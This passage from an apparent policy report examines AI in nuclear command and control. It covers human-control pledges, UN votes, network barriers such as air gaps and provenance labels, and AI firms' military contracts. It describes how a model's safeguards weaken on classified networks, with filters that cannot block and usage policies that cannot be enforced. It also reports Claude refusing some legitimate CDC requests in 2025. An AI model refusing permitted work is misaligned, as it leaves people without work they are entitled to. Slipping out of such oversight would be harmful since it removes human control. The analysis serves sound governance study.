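Congress also used the defence act for fiscal year 2025 to make it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that humans must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy covers how the weapons function and how crews confirm that an order is genuine as well. These safeguards all concern the weapons themselves or what happens after the President has decided. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by denying federal money to any system that could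 launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

### The four states without a promise

Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have made no comparable commitment. That does not mean any of them intends to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. India's nuclear doctrine, for example, reserves the decision to retaliate for its civilian political leaders, although it does not mention AI. Israel could not easily make such a commitment because it does not admit to having nuclear weapons.

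North Korea is more worrying because of its 2022 law on automatic nuclear strikes. "Automatic" may only mean that officers already have their orders, but a government that wanted to promise human control would probably have to clarify what the word means.

Russia matters most because of the size of its arsenal. In May 2024, American officials publicly urged it to make the promise, without success. According to an article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, Russia uses or plans to use AI to improve its missile warning system and make its control of nuclear weapons more resilient. The article expresses doubt about outside restrictions in these conditions but describes value in countries telling one another what they intend. Moscow might agree to that kind of exchange more readily than to a formal commitment.

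States could extend the promises at conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which last held a full review in 2026. A text that all the participants accepted could add Russia to the list, but not the other three states that have made no promise, which are outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### The votes at the United Nations

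In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Assembly passed the non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that contain AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not independently initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

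No nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations. China, India and Pakistan abstained. France, Britain and the United States thus voted against a demand that closely resembled their own promise.

*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, gives the states' reasons. The three Western states objected that the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for NC3, and China had similar reasons for abstaining. The objection is accurate, since the text describes benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification. Russia thought it was too early for the Assembly to discuss the subject because the nuclear-armed states had not yet discussed it among themselves.

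Pakistan raised the objection most relevant to spillover, arguing that the resolution left out risks that arise beyond NC3 systems. An AI targeting tool in a conventional headquarters would pose one such risk, though Pakistan may have had others in mind.

The American vote was part of a broader change under President Trump. The United States supported a resolution on military AI in general in 2024, but voted against a similar one in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American explanation that the 2025 resolution could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". According to Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, American diplomats also said that trying to settle the future of AI at the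 UN would grossly violate national sovereignty.

The administration seems to object to UN control rather than human control. In March 2025, under Trump, the head of Strategic Command told the Senate that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". But the command is also using more AI. Its current head said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help to analyse and interpret large amounts of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes this statement as a sign of danger. This use of AI is compatible with the commitment to human control as long as analysing data does not count as deciding.

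The resolution on military AI passed easily despite the American vote. It led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on the subject (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The talks were informal, but their subject was broad enough to include conventional military AI that affects nuclear decisions.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 members of the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

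### From sensor to order

In 2021 a US national commission on AI described how information usually travels from a sensor, through a series of people, to a weapon that can hit the target. It expected AI to automate some of the stages in between. This could affect a nuclear decision if, for example, two nuclear-armed states were fighting a conventional war and one used AI to search for the other's missile launchers.

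| Step | Does the Biden–Xi statement cover it? | Do the 2022 paper and the Blueprint cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A vision model labels trucks in a satellite image as missile launchers | No | Only if the step is "critical" |
| A language model combines the labels with intercepted messages and reports that nuclear missiles are leaving their base | No | Only if the step is "critical" |
| Officials brief the President that a nuclear attack may be coming | No | Probably |
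| Planning software ranks the possible responses | No | Probably |
| The President chooses a response | Yes | Yes |
| Staff send the order and crews carry it out | Not explicitly | Yes |

The first two steps happen in conventional intelligence work. The analysts are looking for targets for conventional weapons, so at the time there might not be anyone who sees these steps as critical to a nuclear decision. They become critical only when the report reaches the President, after the AI has been used. The UN resolution does not solve this problem, because it covers nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and these tools may not be part of any such system.

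Even where a promise applies, it may change little. Suppose a vision model mistakes fuel trucks for launchers. An analyst confirms the labels, an officer edits the report and a general presents it, but nobody notices the error. The government has arguably kept the most demanding version of the promise, because humans were involved in every step, yet the President still decides on the basis of a false report. Humans were also in charge when American forces prepared to board the Chinese ship in 2026.

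Governments could reply that a promise about nuclear weapons cannot reasonably cover the steps that lead up to a decision to use them, such as intelligence analysis. Presidents have always relied on imperfect intelligence, and no general commitment can guarantee its accuracy. A promise that covered every tool an analyst uses would also be nearly impossible to define or keep. This is a fair defence of the narrow wording, but it means that governments need other safeguards for those earlier steps and cannot claim that the promise covers them.

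Differences in terminology make the gap harder to see. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) explains that in China, NC3 refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for planning and for monitoring the situation. If both countries promised human control over NC3 in the same words, the American promise could cover more. States have also not agreed on whether human control requires a person to approve each action or only to be able to stop it.

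Su, Wan and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising and work out what human oversight means for each nuclear function. Shanahan proposes, more specifically, that American leaders require officials to disclose any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would help a president ask better questions, but it depends on the people who write the assessment knowing that AI produced some of their evidence. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards.

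Other countries would find it very hard to detect a breach of any of these promises. NC3 systems are secret, and a missile looks the same whether a person or a program gave the order to fire it. Even if a government invited foreign observers to a launch exercise, it could change the software the next day. The General Assembly asks only for voluntary reports on states' policies. A whistleblower or a leaked document might reveal a breach, but probably not during a crisis.

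### Could automated threats be useful?

A state might also want other countries to believe that it has given up human control of its nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that automation could make nuclear threats more effective. If Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to Estonia's aid, the threat would be hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation and break a strong international norm against using nuclear weapons. Other countries might find the threat more believable if a machine would launch the attack regardless than if a leader could still reconsider.

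They tested this idea in a survey experiment with members of the British Parliament and the British public. Participants read about an invasion of Estonia in which Russia threatened Britain and other NATO countries. When Russia had automated its threat, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

The idea has a partial precedent in Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer. A human still made the final decision, and the system was meant to ensure retaliation after a first strike. American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a dead hand for the same defensive purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz are concerned instead about a state that uses automation to get away with an invasion.

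The experiment is good evidence that an automated threat can sound more convincing, at least in a survey. It does not show that a real government would back down, since no respondent faced the consequences of abandoning Estonia. Making such a threat would also be extremely risky for the state that made it. Suppose, using invented figures, that NATO stays out of 40 in 100 such crises when a human controls the threatened launch, and 60 in 100 when a machine does. Automation then lets the invader avoid NATO intervention in 20 more crises. But if the machine works as announced, it also starts a nuclear war in each of the 40 crises in which NATO intervenes anyway.

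A sensible leader would therefore prefer to bluff by announcing an automatic system and secretly keeping an off switch. NATO governments would suspect this, and Russia could not easily prove them wrong. Russia would have to show them the software and convince them that nobody could change it, but seeing the software would also teach them how to deceive or disable it.

The machine would also have to recognise when NATO had intervened. NATO already keeps a British-led force in Estonia, so the machine would have to distinguish reinforcements from troops who were there before the war. It would probably rely on the same satellites, vision models and intercepted messages as conventional intelligence. With no one to question it, a mistake in any of these could start a nuclear war. This would be the most dangerous form of spillover from conventional AI to nuclear use.

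Given these objections, a careful government is unlikely to build such a system, but a desperate one might. Shanahan warns that even a mistaken belief that a state is reducing human oversight of its nuclear weapons could be destabilising. This is one argument for human control commitments, even if nobody can verify them. A government that has publicly promised human control would find it awkward to announce an automated threat, but Russia, the state in the survey scenario, has made no such promise.

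### Limits on attacking nuclear forces

Commitments to human control do not address provocation. If a general approves an AI-assisted strike on an enemy's early-warning radar, the attacker has kept its promise, but the enemy may still fear that a nuclear attack is next. States could reduce this danger by agreeing not to attack certain targets. The agreement would not need to mention AI, because it would cover strikes on those targets whether or not software recommended them.

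Specialists in arms control have proposed that nuclear-armed states promise not to attack one another's nuclear command systems or early-warning satellites. One version would bar spacecraft from keep-out zones around other countries' satellites in high orbits. Countries can track large objects in those orbits, so they could often see a spacecraft enter a zone before it did any damage. The zones would not prevent jamming, cyberattacks or strikes on ground stations, which would be harder to detect and to trace to a government.

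The main obstacle is entanglement. Early-warning satellites also help in conventional war, so an enemy that promised to leave them alone would give up a real military advantage. A state under attack might decide that the promise was not worth keeping.

The existing agreements are weaker than these proposals. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any sign of interference with their missile warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement gives Washington and Moscow a reason to talk before they react, but it does not forbid the interference, and China is not a party. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, protected the satellites each side used to check the other's compliance, but it expired in early 2026.

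India and Pakistan have gone further by promising, in an agreement signed in 1988, not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They exchange lists of these sites every January. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and other sites that hold nuclear material. It applies to AI-assisted conventional attacks because it makes no exception for how a country chooses or guides its weapons. The lists give military planners exact locations to avoid, which they could enter into their targeting software.

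But the agreement does not mention missile units, air bases or command posts. India's strike on the Nur Khan air base in May 2025 therefore did not clearly break it, even though a nuclear headquarters is nearby. A bunker that stores warheads might count as a site with nuclear material, but neither country would want to put one on its list.

A breach would be fairly easy to detect if it damaged a reactor or released radioactive material. During the fighting in 2025, rumours spread that India had struck Kirana Hills, where Pakistan reportedly has underground nuclear storage. India denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no radiation release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. The agency's finding was evidence against a serious leak, but it could not rule out a strike that released no radiation.

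The Indian and Pakistani lists would be a poor model for mobile missiles, which depend on staying hidden to survive. Governments could instead promise not to attack particular types of missile, as long as the owner armed those types only with nuclear warheads. This would not work for dual-capable missiles such as China's DF-26, because an enemy would want to destroy the conventionally armed ones.

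### General rules on military AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in November 2023, applies to conventional military AI. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it. They agreed to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test their systems and train users to avoid automation bias. China and Russia did not join.

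These measures could prevent some of the errors that lead to spillover. A trained analyst might have checked the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship, and a senior official might stop an operation that came too close to nuclear forces. But the United States removed the nuclear wording, so nothing in the declaration requires that official to ask whether a conventional target also has a nuclear role. An army could therefore follow every recommendation and still destroy a nuclear command post by mistake.

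The declaration does not provide for inspectors or require states to report failures. Other states would usually learn of a breach only through a leak or an investigation after something had gone wrong.

In its own 2021 principles, China declared that states should never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, and proposed that each state set up a mechanism to hold humans responsible. The principle against starting wars could be read as forbidding an AI-assisted surprise attack on another country's nuclear forces, but it would be hard to enforce because governments nearly always describe their own wars as defensive.

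Governments may soon have more specific rules for autonomous weapons. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 21 November, a UN conference in Geneva decided to develop rules for them by 2028 (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged the delegates to work towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026), but after opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia, they left open whether the rules would be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

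How much the rules would help depends on what they cover. In earlier drafts, negotiators described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. That definition would include a drone that searches for missile launchers and destroys them on its own, but not Maven, which recommends targets for a person to approve. Yet a system like Maven could direct far more strikes against nuclear forces than a few autonomous drones could carry out.

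The negotiators could also restrict the targets of autonomous weapons, for instance by forbidding attacks on missile launchers that might be nuclear. Armies would resist this, because conventional launchers are among the targets they most want to find quickly.

A breach would be difficult to prove. The same drone may attack with or without a human's approval, depending on a software setting. Investigators could look for a radio link or recover data from the wreckage, but neither would necessarily show who approved the last attack. The army that launched the drone might have a record of the approval, but a government accused of breaking the rules would have little reason to share it.

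## Which technical and organisational barriers can keep the systems apart?

Promises of human control mostly don't cover intelligence work, but technical and organisational barriers can. Some barriers stop software or data from moving between conventional and nuclear systems. Others help the people who receive a finding judge how far to rely on it. No single barrier prevents all three of reuse, influence and provocation, and the strictest ones can keep out information that would have prevented a mistake.

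An invented example makes the barriers easier to compare. The United States and China are fighting a conventional war. An American vision model finds a mobile crane in a radar satellite image and mislabels it as a mobile missile launcher. Software links it with two later sightings into a track that ends at a clearing where Chinese missile units have trained. A language model then writes a report that a nuclear missile launcher has moved to a launch position. Commanders at the regional headquarters want to hit the supposed launcher with a conventional weapon, and an officer there also passes the report to a nuclear warning centre, whose staff are trying to judge whether China is about to launch a nuclear attack.

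### Separate networks and one-way links

The strictest form of separation is an air gap, a setup in which two networks have no electronic connection. Software on the conventional network then cannot spread to the nuclear one or send it data, so an air gap mainly blocks reuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants at a February 2025 workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists suggested air gaps to stop AI agents from spreading into other systems.

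An air gap would stop a false track sent through an automatic data feed, but not one that an officer read out over the telephone or someone carried across on a portable drive. In 2008 a flash drive introduced malicious code into US Central Command's networks, including classified ones. Air gaps are also expensive, because each side needs its own equipment and staff have to bring in every software update by hand.

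A one-way link is less drastic. It sends light from a transmitter on one network to a receiver on the other, with no hardware for a reply. Its direction determines what it protects. Intelligence agencies usually point such links into the secret network, so that information can enter without secrets leaking out. Such a link would carry the false track into the warning centre. Nuclear power plants point theirs outwards, so that engineers elsewhere can read the instruments without anyone being able to reach the controls. An outward link from the nuclear network would keep the false track out, but it would also block everything else that conventional forces had seen.

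Many military networks exchange data through a guard, a filter that passes a message only if its format and classification satisfy set rules. A guard would let the false track through, because it looks exactly like a true one. Guards also depend on correct classification, and the Pentagon has begun to give some of that work to AI. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a trial that covers both classification and the handling of sensitive material. The trial may never involve nuclear networks, but if it did, one AI tool would help determine whether another tool's output could pass the guard.

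### Labels that record where a finding came from

A label attached to a finding can record the original image, the time, the model and its version, and whether a person has checked the result. It doesn't block anything, but it counters influence by helping the recipient judge how much to trust a report. Lillis and Cohen found that officers handling the report on the Chinese ship learned of the chatbot's role only just before the planned boarding. With a label, they could have known from the start.

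Labels can also expose circular reporting. Suppose the warning centre receives the false track from the regional headquarters and a similar warning from an intelligence agency. If both labels lead back to the same radar image, the staff know they have only one piece of evidence. A digital signature can show whether anyone has altered a label since the software created it.

The false track would probably lose its label when the language model turned it into a sentence, unless the software copied the label into every later document. An officer who retyped the sentence would also drop the label. Agencies also have a reason to remove labels, because a full account of where a finding came from can reveal a secret source.

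A note that someone used AI also conveys little if AI contributes to nearly every report. A more useful label for the track would specify that one vision model identified the truck, nobody looked at the image, and no evidence showed what kind of warhead it carried.

### Confirmation by different kinds of sensor

The American rule that two kinds of sensor must detect a missile attack works because they fail for different reasons. Sunlight on high clouds can cause a false detection by an infrared satellite, but it does not produce a radar echo. This limits the influence of a single bad reading. The rule requires expensive satellites and radars, and it leaves the leader less time to decide, since a ground radar cannot detect a distant missile until the missile rises above the horizon.

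Shared software can undo much of this protection. Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If these alarms are independent, both will occur on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. Now suppose a single program interprets both sets of data, and on one day in 10,000 it wrongly detects an attack in both. A double false alarm will then occur about once in 27 years, which is a hundred times as often, even though the program fails only a tenth as often as either sensor system.

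In November 1979, data from an exercise entered the live American warning computers, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Several headquarters saw the same false attack, so comparing screens would not have exposed it. Officers checked with the sensor sites, which had detected nothing. The military later built a separate facility for testing warning software.

AI can also improve confirmation. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other programs could detect a malfunctioning sensor, or compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, though this comparison would be less reliable for a new type of missile.

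The rule would not catch the false track, because nothing has been launched. The warning centre could apply its own version of the rule by requesting an ordinary photograph of the clearing or intercepted radio signals from a missile crew. This would help only if a person or a different model examined the new evidence. Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck its intelligence, but a vision model that mistakes a crane for a launcher in one image may well make the same mistake in the next.

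### Nuclear certification and software updates

In the United States, equipment that carries or controls nuclear weapons needs nuclear certification. Engineers must show that it will not arm or release a weapon by accident or without authorization, and that it will work when a valid order arrives. The F-35A fighter was certified to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb in October 2023, after more than ten years of work. When engineers change certified hardware or software, they must determine whether it needs recertification.

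Certification is a strong barrier to reuse. A nuclear unit cannot simply install a conventional targeting model in a certified weapon system, even if the supplier's contract allows it. But certification suits ordinary software better than machine learning. Engineers can check an ordinary program against a written specification, whereas nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels should count as a missile launcher, so engineers have to rely on tests. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes fewer than one error in 10,000 images, they would need it to classify about 30,000 images in a row correctly, and those images would have to resemble those of a real war.

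Retraining can make a model fail on images it used to recognise, so a careful certifier would repeat the tests after each update. This is hard to do as often as conventional military software is updated. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" came into force in September 2026. A nuclear unit could keep the version it had certified, but that version would become worse at detecting the enemy's decoys as they changed.

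Certification does not stop the false track, because the track is information that the warning centre can use without installing anything. The centre could extend certification by accepting tracks only from models that had passed its own tests, but it would then lose the output of most conventional tools, including some correct warnings.

### Separate staffs and training

If different people do nuclear and conventional work, they are less likely to carry tools and habits from one to the other. Mistakes can also follow when nuclear work loses its special status. In August 2007, US airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, whose crew flew them to Louisiana. About 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. Investigators found that attention to the nuclear mission had declined over many years, and in 2009 the US Air Force created Global Strike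 Command to run its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

Separate staffs need more people and may know less about one another's tools. An analyst who uses the vision model every day might know that it confuses cranes with launchers, but a nuclear warning officer who has never used it would not. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, describes a larger version of the same problem, in which the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

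It would therefore be better to separate the jobs but teach each staff how the other's tools fail. Participants in the 2025 workshop also worried that people who rely on AI would lose the skill to work without it. Regular exercises in which the software is wrong or unavailable could slow that loss. With such training, the warning officer might ask to see the radar image before briefing anyone about the track, though there might not be time in a fast crisis.

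### Visible separation of weapons

States can also build or modify delivery systems so that outsiders can tell nuclear from conventional ones. This is the only barrier here that directly reduces provocation, because it changes what the adversary sees. Under the New START treaty, the United States altered its B-1 bombers and some of its B-52s so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and Russian inspectors could examine the changes. Inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty has expired.

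In the 2000s the Pentagon wanted to put conventional warheads on some of its submarine-launched Trident missiles. Congress refused to pay for this, partly out of concern that Russia might mistake a conventional Trident for a nuclear one.

Separation costs money because a military needs more types of missile. It can also make nuclear launchers easier to identify and attack, which may alarm a country with few of them. An enemy that cannot see the warheads may also doubt that the systems are separate.

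If China used clearly different trucks for its nuclear and conventional missiles, there would have been less basis for the American model to classify the launcher it reported as nuclear. The model could still have misclassified a crane as one of the nuclear trucks. Visible separation works best when the vehicle really is a missile launcher and only its warhead is in doubt.

### Where Directive 3000.09 applies

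The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires senior officials to review most of these weapons before formal development and again before they enter service.

The drone would need this senior review if the regional headquarters sent it to search the clearing and attack any launcher it recognised. It would count as semi-autonomous, and so be exempt, if an officer selected the launcher on a screen and the drone only flew to it. The vision model that produced the track and the language model that described it are not weapons, so neither needs the review.

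The directive's rule on modifications could still catch some spillover. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or intended targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If an army had approval for an autonomous drone to attack tanks and then trained it to hunt missile launchers, it would probably have to go back to the senior officials, who could ask whether any of those launchers might be nuclear. But the directive contains no list of forbidden weapons, and the official who presented the 2023 version told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

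That version, from January 2023, was still in force in June 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Secretary of Defense that a hurried revision might shorten testing or weaken human judgement over the use of force.

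CSIS wants a broader definition that treats software for combining sensor data and selecting targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then come much closer to covering the tools that matter for spillover. Officials would also have to decide how to distinguish weapons from ordinary intelligence analysis, and a very broad definition of a weapon could require them to review a great deal of harmless software.

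### Proposals and what governments have adopted

The United States already has several of these barriers, including the two-sensor rule, nuclear certification and some separate networks. But as far as participants in the 2025 workshop knew, it had no way to decide where AI belonged among them, with "no process or metrics yet in place" to assess proposals for more AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The participants included government officials, but the meeting was unclassified, so a secret process could have existed.

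The workshop report recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority. It also recommends that officials compare each proposed use of AI with simpler ways to get the same benefit. Participants were least worried about AI output that people had time to check. People would have time to check the false track on a quiet day, but not during a war.

A more detailed plan appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy memo by a fellow on an AI safety programme. Five defence and nuclear bodies, including Strategic Command, would write a common framework for three kinds of test:

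- **False output:** Testers would measure how often a model makes things up, under realistic conditions and with data like that of its intended use.
- **Human reliance:** Operators would use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, to show whether they still questioned it.
- **Security:** Specialists would attack both the system and its operators with known methods, such as corrupted training data.

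The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would run the tests. The AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees nuclear modernisation. These are good tests, especially the one with tired operators. But the framework covers AI used within NC3 and in maintaining the warhead stockpile. The vision model in the example belongs to a conventional headquarters, so the framework probably wouldn't cover it.

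The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are regular, independent examinations of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. Earlier US reviews lacked the emphasis on AI. The Pentagon appointed an independent committee to conduct one in 1990, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that engineers can test a system adequately and that it will then behave largely as designed. It includes intelligence analysis and targeting among the relevant uses of AI, so a review on its model could trace the false track back to its source.

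John Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, emphasises conventional systems even more. In a September 2026 speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026), he argued that the most serious risks may come from AI that changes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions, even if it has no authority over nuclear weapons. *Arms Control Today* published remarks by him in November under the title "Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations", according to the journal's publisher, the Arms Control Association.

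In his article a year earlier, Shanahan had proposed that, as a practical first step, military and intelligence leaders map the ways AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and test them with mock attacks. Of all these proposals, this one addresses spillover most directly. It would also be a huge task, because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more conventional systems feed into them. Shanahan thinks that exercises and war games are crucial but that no simulation can capture the whole system in a real crisis.

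There is no public sign that any nuclear-armed state, including the United States, has adopted the Federation's framework, AI-informed fail-safe reviews or Shanahan's mapping. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative still described the necessary safety frameworks as missing. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for independent audits and regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, which would at least show whether this had changed. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a joint project with the Arms Control Association and a research group at Berkeley, should produce more options.

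### The case for shared systems

Cost is one serious argument against keeping nuclear and conventional systems apart. The American nuclear modernisation programme will already cost at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years, according to an estimate in the Federation's policy memo. Separate satellites, networks and staffs would increase that cost.

Shared systems may also survive an attack better. Suppose an enemy has a 50% chance of cutting each communication link, independently of the others. If nuclear orders can use only four dedicated links, the chance of losing all of them is about 6%. If the orders can use ten links that also serve conventional forces, it falls to about 0.1%. However, an enemy in a conventional war has more reason to attack shared links. If that raised the chance of losing each one to 80%, the chance of losing all ten would be about 11%, worse than with four dedicated links.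 In this example, sharing helps only if the chance of losing each shared link stays below about 76%.

Sharing more information can prevent false alarms as well as spread them. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine. The alert reached President Yeltsin because Norway's advance notice of the launch had not reached the operators. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) likewise list greater confidence in warnings among the possible benefits of new commercial technology for nuclear security, but they also list new paths to nuclear use among its risks.

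Specialists disagree about which tasks would gain most from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies opportunities in planning and in predicting when equipment will need repair. The workshop participants agreed about maintenance but considered planning one of the riskier uses. They also pointed out that AI is only one way to give leaders more time. A government that did not plan to launch its missiles before the enemy's missiles arrived would have less need for quick answers from software.

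The arguments for sharing are strongest for communication links and original sensor data, and weakest for an AI tool's conclusions. A military could let nuclear orders travel over conventional satellites and give the warning centre access to conventional images, but refuse to treat an AI-generated track as a warning until someone had checked it independently. This would take extra analysts and some time. In the example, the centre would receive the radar image along with the claim about the launcher, and an analyst who compared the image with an ordinary photograph would have a good chance of recognising the crane.

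## Can AI companies' terms of use keep models out of these weapons?

AI companies can forbid armed forces to use their models for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but they have little power to enforce the ban once a model is running on a classified network. Most known military contracts don't mention nuclear planning. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, although its best-known episode concerned a missile attack on the United States.

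### How a model reaches a classified network

The military usually gets general-purpose models through other companies. It got Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon, whose cloud already held classified material for the intelligence agencies, and Palantir, which began offering Claude in its military software in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic supplies a finished copy of the model. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test it, and military staff then use it on a network that Anthropic cannot monitor.

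The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the best public account of which safeguards stay with a model. It describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Trained refusals are part of the model, so they stay with it, though a company can train a government version to refuse less. Filters are separate programs that check questions and answers, so they work only if someone installs them alongside the model and lets them block messages. The usage policy is a list of forbidden uses that the customer accepts by contract.

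Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a filter that gives each prompt a risk score. The filter cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The judge called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

Stricter safeguards can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to arrange an exception.

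### What the companies' terms cover

The table compares what is public about four companies' terms for the US military.

| Company | Permitted military use | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Missile defence | Safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Set by contract | Public policy bans even planning their use; full military terms not public | Anthropic says it offered to allow it | Cannot block prompts on Claude Gov |
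| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Not mentioned in the published terms | Not mentioned | OpenAI controls them |
| Google | Any lawful purpose, reportedly | Not mentioned in the reported terms | Not mentioned | Google reportedly adjusts them on request |
| xAI | Any lawful purpose, reportedly | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the strictest. It forbids customers to design, make, use or "plan the deployment of" these weapons, and also bans targeting and battlefield management. But Anthropic can agree to different limits with governments. In 2025, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of an exception and kept the ban on designing or using weapons. By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms also allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic then offered to drop most of the remaining limits and insisted on only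 two, neither about nuclear weapons. So a ban on nuclear planning might have disappeared even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's final offer.

The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bars its models from taking over high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval under law or Pentagon policy. That should cover a nuclear launch, because the Pentagon says its policy still requires a human in the loop. It would not cover drafting the options a president chooses from. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would also need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. That requirement might keep the models out of some intelligence work, but probably not out of a military command like the one whose analyst wrote the false report on the Chinese ship.

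Google's contract is classified, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* traces the reported terms to an anonymous source. Under the wording quoted by Tom's Hardware, the system shouldn't be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety mechanisms, whereas Google agreed to change its settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Even less is known about xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX. Fortune (2026) reports that it accepted use for "any lawful purpose" on classified networks before Google did.

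A contract that permits all lawful purposes excludes chemical and biological attacks because they are illegal, apart from disputed cases such as the American defensive use of tear gas. But it permits nuclear planning, which is a lawful and routine job of the US armed forces, unless another clause forbids it.

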